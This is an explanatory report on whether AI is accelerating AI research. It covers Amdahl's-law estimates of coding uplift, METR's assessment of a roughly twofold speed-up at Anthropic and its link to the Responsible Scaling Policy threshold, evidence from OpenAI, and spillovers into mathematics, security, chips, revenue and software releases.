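Feedback could still become self-sustaining in this model if each generation of agents finds enough improvements to make the next generation's reach grow by more than its own did. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty call their version of the feedback a proof of concept. It leaves out compute shortages, the help agents give people, and the possibility that a human discovery such as Muon creates new easy improvements for agents to find.

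### From more code to more research

Speeding up one research task speeds up research as a whole by less, because the other tasks still take time. This is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the time, so it is done 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only twofold. At Anthropic, human review of all the new code has already become a bottleneck. Planning also still takes human time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

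When code takes less effort to write, researchers can use more of it, for instance by running a quick experiment instead of working out the answer on paper. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this change because it assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, and Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

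Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold rise in code would increase research output, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If a 1 per cent increase in code then raises research output by 0.5 per cent, eight times the code gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times the output.

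This result may depend on how easily code can replace other work. Let σ now be the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table shows what would have to be true at each value of σ for code output to have risen eightfold, assuming researchers divide their time optimally.

| σ | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6-fold |
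| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.1-fold |

The uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work (σ), because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it as coding gets faster, so coding must have become enormously faster for code output to rise eightfold, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, the speed-up per hour can be much smaller, because researchers now spend most of their time coding. This cancellation is a mathematical coincidence and is closest when code output rises about 7.4-fold (e<sup>2</sup>). At a σ of zero, where Amdahl's law holds exactly, code output could at most have doubled.

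The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa set this share at a half, roughly the median of the values that people found reasonable when asked. At one third, the simplest version gives an uplift of exactly 2, and at a quarter it gives 1.7.

The eightfold figure may also include code that is longer or less useful than before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.8, Kwa's rough central estimate, would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about twofold. Researchers also use AI to write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long and half of it had almost no value, the real increase would be 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6-fold.

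Some of this extra work is useful, so it is hard to know how much to subtract for it. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic doubts that anyone would have done the work without AI. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5-fold. Including AI's help with other tasks would raise the uplift. For example, a 1.3-fold speed-up on those tasks would raise an uplift of 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold.

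Even this figure measures an uplift in labour, and research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same compute, a 2.8-fold labour uplift makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold uplift. This may reconcile Kwa's figure with the Mythos Preview system card, which put the effect of AI on Anthropic's overall progress "well short of" a doubling.

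The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff is harder to reconcile with that judgement. By the same formula, a fourfold gain would make research 2.1 times as fast, so either the staff overestimated their gains or extra labour contributes less than the formula assumes.

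## Signs of acceleration inside AI companies

In spring 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had much less than doubled its overall pace of progress. By autumn, METR estimated from the company's internal records that the pace had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. METR's estimate is more direct evidence about the feedback loop than polls or coding trials, because it is about how fast the models improve rather than how much code developers write.

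### METR's assessment

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on headcount, AI use and training compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a fuller list from METR, which adds metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

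*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that they now have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

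Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3x or 3x.

The public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated internal models by the day most Anthropic staff could use them, so unreleased models appear on the same timeline as released ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15.

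METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI.

### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines how far apart two scores lie. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

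The starting date also affects the measured acceleration, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before late 2025. Suppose the last model before October 2025 scored four points below the underlying trend. A simple comparison of two dates a year apart would then show a gain of 29 points when the true gain was 25, and a 1.9-fold acceleration when the true one was 1.7-fold.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the 1.9 an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' inflated scores distort the comparison. The public data don't show which is right. The second explanation also assumes that Anthropic didn't change how much it tunes to benchmarks. If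 it began to train more heavily for such tests in late 2025, AECI growth would have sped up without an equal gain in general ability.

Benchmarks could also hide an acceleration. dprkay suggests that benchmark makers respond to the latest models and developers respond to the latest benchmarks, which might pull the scores towards a straight line however capability is actually changing.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

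Much of the rise came with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored far above the company's earlier models and belonged to a new family larger than the Opus models. The jump could have been a one-off gain from scale, after which progress would return to its old pace from a higher level, or it could have been the start of a lasting change in pace. A one-off gain would raise every later forecast by the same number of points, while a faster pace would raise them by more each year.

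Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But in that case the unreleased models should have improved at about the old rate of 15 points a year, and they kept improving faster. An earlier estimate from Anthropic's data put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

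The data are also consistent with a combination of the two: dprkay got a good fit with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the model to use, raised that ratio to 1.69. These fits depend partly on a guess about which unnamed internal model belongs to the Mythos family. dprkay thinks the acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

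The Opus models have lately improved faster than the Mythos models, by about 35 points a year against 27 to 29. That can't last long, since the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay attributes the catch-up to distillation, in which Anthropic trains Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, as it now can. Part of the recent slope may therefore be temporary, even if the underlying change lasts.

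### Whether AI is the cause

A steeper slope can have causes other than AI. METR confidently ruled out the most obvious one, faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could have hired more researchers or found a better use for the same compute.

In interviews with METR, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Among the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring and a third researcher who favoured another cause besides AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff reached no consensus on AI's share, so the 80 per cent is METR's judgement of mixed evidence.

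The best-developed rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Since then the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without such training. nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened a year later, also by a factor of about two. Each company has sped up once, and its trend has stayed roughly straight since.

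On this account, Anthropic's faster pace could persist without any help from AI, as OpenAI's did after 2024, when coding agents were still weak. METR's finding on compute is evidence against the idea that Anthropic just used more compute for training, but not that it learned to use the same compute better. METR thinks non-AI causes played a large role in late 2025. The remaining disagreement is about 2026, for which much of METR's evidence is redacted. The non-AI account would be hard to defend if Anthropic's slope steepened a second time, as dprkay suspects it has.

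A trend pooled across companies can accelerate even when no single company does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over the period, OpenAI grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

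Another limit of the index is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) doubts how far this evidence applies to more complex work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. We would expect a doubled pace on well-specified tasks if the feedback loop were improving narrow capabilities first, but that pace doesn't show how fast broad capabilities are improving.

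### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to estimate this multiplier, the labour uplift, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

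Cotra measures capability by effective compute and assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra growth. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute one unit of logarithmic growth each, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra regards 2.5 to 3 as reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

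The next step converts the speed-up in algorithmic progress into a labour uplift. Cotra assumes that AI has not increased the compute available for experiments, and that labour and this compute matter equally, so the pace of research is proportional to labour<sup>0.5</sup> × compute<sup>0.5</sup>. The labour uplift is then the square of the algorithmic speed-up, which gives 4 to 9. The table shows how much this result depends on labour's exponent. The exponent would be one third if staff made up a third of research spending, and it is 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula.

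| Labour's exponent | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows about as fast as before, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10, with a wide margin either way.

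The growth model from the earlier sections gives a check on that last step. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past three months, it is now about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. With a return to research of 1, keeping up that pace takes 1.5 times the research effort, which raises the necessary labour uplift from about 6 to 14. With a return of 2, the uplift rises only to about 9. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits a fairly high return to research, or a shorter period of acceleration.

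Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, with reading, thinking and typing all sped up. This would usually achieve more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. A tenfold uplift is far larger than any that trials have measured.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Self-reports have been badly wrong before, and the calculated figure is sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress has sped up only 1.4-fold and the two inputs previously contributed equally, algorithms are improving 1.8 times as fast as before and the initial uplift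 is about 3, which is closer to the fourfold gain staff reported in March.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

The exact size of the speed-up has some practical importance because Anthropic's safety commitments depend partly on it. In May 2026 METR criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic sets out its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the policy that took effect in July has a threshold for this case. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

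In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, which was too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below two.

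METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, personally agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

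Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing for a public sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

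Either basis is enough under the policy, but they differ as evidence because an expectation adds a company's forecast to METR's measurement without confirming it. METR and the policy also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. For the policy's purpose, METR's baseline is too fast and its ratio too low if AI was already helping in 2025, but the ratio is too high if Anthropic had an earlier period of unusually fast progress.

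### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If other companies saw a similar acceleration, an explanation specific to Anthropic would be less likely. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) rightly argues that this does not show research is three times as fast, because the figure counts running time whether or not the work is useful. OpenAI also expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

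OpenAI had some reason to play up the numbers, but it published them within days of a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

In November a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, tracked agent use, code, experiments and an OpenAI version of the ECI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the results, including that agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Faster monitoring saves researchers time, but such hard engineering could still slow the feedback loop.

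*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that the November report counts against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of agents about tenfold since July and changed roughly eight times as much code, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. If AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at a competitor with models nearly as good. This plateau does look like a compute bottleneck, but a count of experiments doesn't measure how large they are or how well researchers choose them.

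Data on OpenAI's models themselves suggest a much sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured how well each model predicts a fixed set of text that it had taken from the company's codebase and kept out of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when the model predicts better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second.

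The measure covers only pretraining, so its sevenfold acceleration is not a sevenfold acceleration in capability. It misses what reasoning training added in 2024 and 2025, when the curve was nearly flat. Larger pretraining runs would also make the curve fall faster, and the series alone can't separate their effect from that of better algorithms. METR could rule out larger runs as the explanation at Anthropic because it had internal compute figures. Still, the break in this curve came in February 2026, only months after Anthropic's, and a delayed switch to reasoning training would not obviously produce it.

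Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in real research. Using figures from OpenAI and from the model card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Naam compared the length of task at which the companies' agents succeed 80 per cent of the time in internal work with the time horizon implied by the same models' ECI scores. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

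A gap of that size doesn't rule out a doubled pace, because both horizons could be growing equally fast. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. This may be partly because researchers give agents harder work as they improve, which holds down the success rate at every task length. OpenAI wrote in its September report that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, but also that they were succeeding more often.

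## Whether faster software progress reaches other fields

METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks at one company, Anthropic. Other fields may have sped up too, but a gain in mathematics or medicine changes a forecast of AI capability only if it gives AI development better algorithms, data or chips, or more money.

### Mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2024 AI models could barely solve high school math competition problems. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how quickly this changed. Models proved a run of minor conjectures in early 2026. In May they disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart, and in August OpenAI published ten more proofs. Thompson (2026) writes in *I Know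 Why the Mathematicians Weep* that by mid-October OpenAI had published hundreds of findings, many on problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades.

AI has also solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In September, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and a more general version of it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) describes researchers as both fascinated and uneasy.

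Proofs suit AI because a program can check them, so developers can train models on them as they do on software tasks. A model can also search through many wrong proofs, since rejecting one takes almost no computation. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No referee could have read it, yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified it the next day. The three benchmark measures on which Epoch AI saw AI progress accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, and it warns that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

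Famous proofs don't show how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records of discoveries for a change in trend around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. On one of these records, a list of 100 open problems by the mathematician Ben Green, mathematicians resolved 13 problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more had been resolved by mid-August 2026, counting one that is only half solved. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more in that time would be about one in nine, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

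In August, METR also thought the Millennium problems were too few to be informative, because mathematicians had solved only one since 2000. Two more were then solved within three months. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of two in any given three months is about 1 in 20,000. Even if the old rate is badly wrong, something has clearly changed. But companies choose famous problems to work on, so these results are better evidence of what AI can do than of the average pace of mathematics.

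Ordinary mathematical work has changed less. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server doubled between January and July 2026. But in June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in theorems, tables or figures per paper, and no fall in theorem errors since 2022. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated a personal gain from AI of about 50 per cent. AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but it is still bad at some other steps, and mathematicians who want to understand a result can't leave that to AI.

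Little of this directly benefits AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that might have done so, but it reduces the number of multiplications from the previous best of 49 to 48, a saving of 2 per cent. The training methods matter more, because developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods proved useful in many other fields. Nobody has measured how much this contributed to AI's general progress.

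### Security flaws and faster algorithms

METR found the sharpest change in computer security. The table compares the number of flaws that four software projects or companies disclosed in 2025 with the number they disclosed in 2026, scaled up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold |
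| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold |

In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose 45 per cent from the previous six months, while the number that attackers used rose 10 per cent. Many of the new flaws may be minor, but attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw. Part of the rise in recorded flaws may come from spending, since Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing them. The discoveries help AI development mainly by giving more customers a reason to pay for models.

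Faster algorithms would help AI development far more, but METR saw no clear acceleration in the seven records of progress in optimisation it examined. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that its progress is speeding up. Only one change to it is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, gained less than 1 per cent in its 2025 release, after 13 per cent the year before. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the record by about 23 per cent, but people had made similar improvements in earlier years.

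METR finds this somewhat puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing, and METR would have expected such methods to speed up progress considerably. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI in this field, the problems may suit AI less well, companies may keep their discoveries secret, or the data may be too poor to reveal a change.

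Secrecy could well explain why AI training methods are absent from the public record. Anthropic, for example, has limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps customers with frontier model development. But secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, because its code is public and its developers have no reason to hide a stronger version. Another possible explanation, based on the apple-picking model from the section on experiments, is that after thousands of people have tuned a program for years, an agent can find few of the remaining improvements.

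### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

Patel argues that what happened in mathematics is about to happen in AI research. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but by November thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask important questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel grants this but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so settled conjectures are worth little to them unless they lead to new ideas. AI companies will accept a method that makes models perform better or cost less to train, even if nobody understands why it works.

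Patel also thinks that many advances in AI come from persistence and from combining known ideas, both strengths that models have shown in mathematics. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says someone could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism. A persistent search through combinations of existing ideas might have found it.

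Ord's objection applies more strongly to AI research than this reply suggests. The number of possible mathematical statements grows so fast with their length that a machine proving one every microsecond would never reach most of the interesting ones. By Ord's count, a yes-or-no conjecture contains all but one bit of the information in the finished theorem. Developers also can't easily train models to ask good questions, because they have no automatic way to reward them. AI researchers face a similarly vast number of possible experiments, and testing a bad idea takes far more resources than rejecting a bad proof.

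The size of the experiment matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in training efficiency grew with scale, so a small test might miss the best ideas. The transformer partly supports Patel. Even in Gundlach and colleagues' small models, an LSTM needed eight times as much compute as a modern transformer. Researchers could have noticed that advantage in small experiments, although not how large it would become.

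In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a different challenge, from Cindy Wu. Wu argues that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without cheating, and that this takes data. Patel points out that pretraining already has such a measure, the model's ability to predict unseen text. Another might be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. It found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than architectures did, mainly because people had become better at filtering text and generating synthetic examples. Machine learning researchers can do this without being experts in the subject of the text. These points answer Wu fairly well for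 pretraining, but less well for work such as running a company, where someone must still decide what counts as success.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback would last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says that a software-only explosion requires that better AI keep finding large efficiency gains with a fixed stock of compute and little new outside data. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

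Results in mathematics make Patel's forecast more plausible because they show that models can solve very hard problems when the goal is clear. METR's records of optimisation are stronger evidence about AI research because optimisation is more similar to it, and in those records the public pace had not changed by August. The best support for Patel's forecast is the doubled pace at Anthropic, which METR measured on AI development itself.

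### Chips and data centres

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AI system of the same name cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent and found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. If both savings went entirely to training, they would raise effective compute by about 1.7 per cent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so this gain equals less than three days of growth at that rate.

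The engineering time saved may be worth more than the computing saved. AlphaEvolve reduced the work of tuning a basic routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, the small fast memory near a processor, a task that had previously taken people months. If engineers tune many more routines, the small savings could add up, but Google has given no total.

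Other organisations have reported larger gains. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's own routines probably had less room for improvement because specialists had already worked on them for years. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient by running the training of a small helper model. More efficient generation lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so this gain speeds up AI research almost immediately.

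The effect on chips themselves is harder to judge. Google hasn't said how much faster or cheaper AlphaEvolve's contributions will make its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve also sped up the software that Substrate, a semiconductor company, uses to simulate printing circuits onto silicon. Substrate can now run much larger simulations, but it still has to build and test the equipment. Both gains could be important by the end of the decade but probably won't affect a forecast for next year.

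### Revenue and investment

Revenue feeds back into AI development faster than new chip designs do. In early 2026, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies was growing at an eightfold annual rate, and Anthropic's grew at an 81-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Benjamin Todd, who wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought Anthropic could not sustain that growth because there was not enough compute to serve its customers.

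Investment has grown much more slowly than revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of combined capital spending this year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That is up to 1.8 times their 2025 total, which Tom's Hardware put at about $410 billion in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

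AI revenue pays for only a small part of this. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July, about one seventh of what the four companies plan to invest. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in August that about a third of the computing capacity coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Profits from other businesses and money from investors hoping for future revenue therefore finance much of the expansion. Higher AI revenue still strengthens the loop by making those hopes more credible.

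Rising compute prices also weaken the loop. The cost of renting compute used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, but in spring 2026 Todd reported that it had risen by 30 per cent in four months. A dollar then bought about a third less compute than it would have on the old trend. Todd expects the price to rise further if AI workers become more valuable. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to rent can run roughly ten GPT-5-level AI workers, while an American office worker earns about $50 an hour. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but in the meantime each extra dollar of revenue buys less research.

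Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit compute. Capital and economic growth could matter by 2030. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach $7.8 trillion that year, about a quarter of America's present GDP. Investment on that scale would require that AI had already made the economy much larger, or that investors in many countries believed it soon would.

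So far the effect on GDP is small. Dylan Patel said AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth at the end of 2025. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, since most of the money is spent on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. Investment figures can therefore make the American gain look much larger than it is.

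Expanding the power supply is harder to speed up with software. After AlphaEvolve improved it, a Google model found a workable plan for running an electricity grid in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. This spares grid planners some heavy computation, but a data centre that lacks power still needs a new power station or transmission line.

### Software releases and medicine

AI investment will pay off more slowly if extra code doesn't turn into products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures whether it does, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted AI tools with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

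| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3-fold |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that people still review changes and decide what to release. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. With that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links implies that if coding made up half the cost of software and became free, output would rise by only 26 per cent.

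Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it can measure quality only indirectly.

That omission matters for AI forecasts because much of an AI company's research code never becomes a product. An engineer can write a script, run an experiment and use the result the same day. The gap between code and releases therefore slows the revenue loop more than the algorithm loop, where the main constraints are compute and the choice of experiments.

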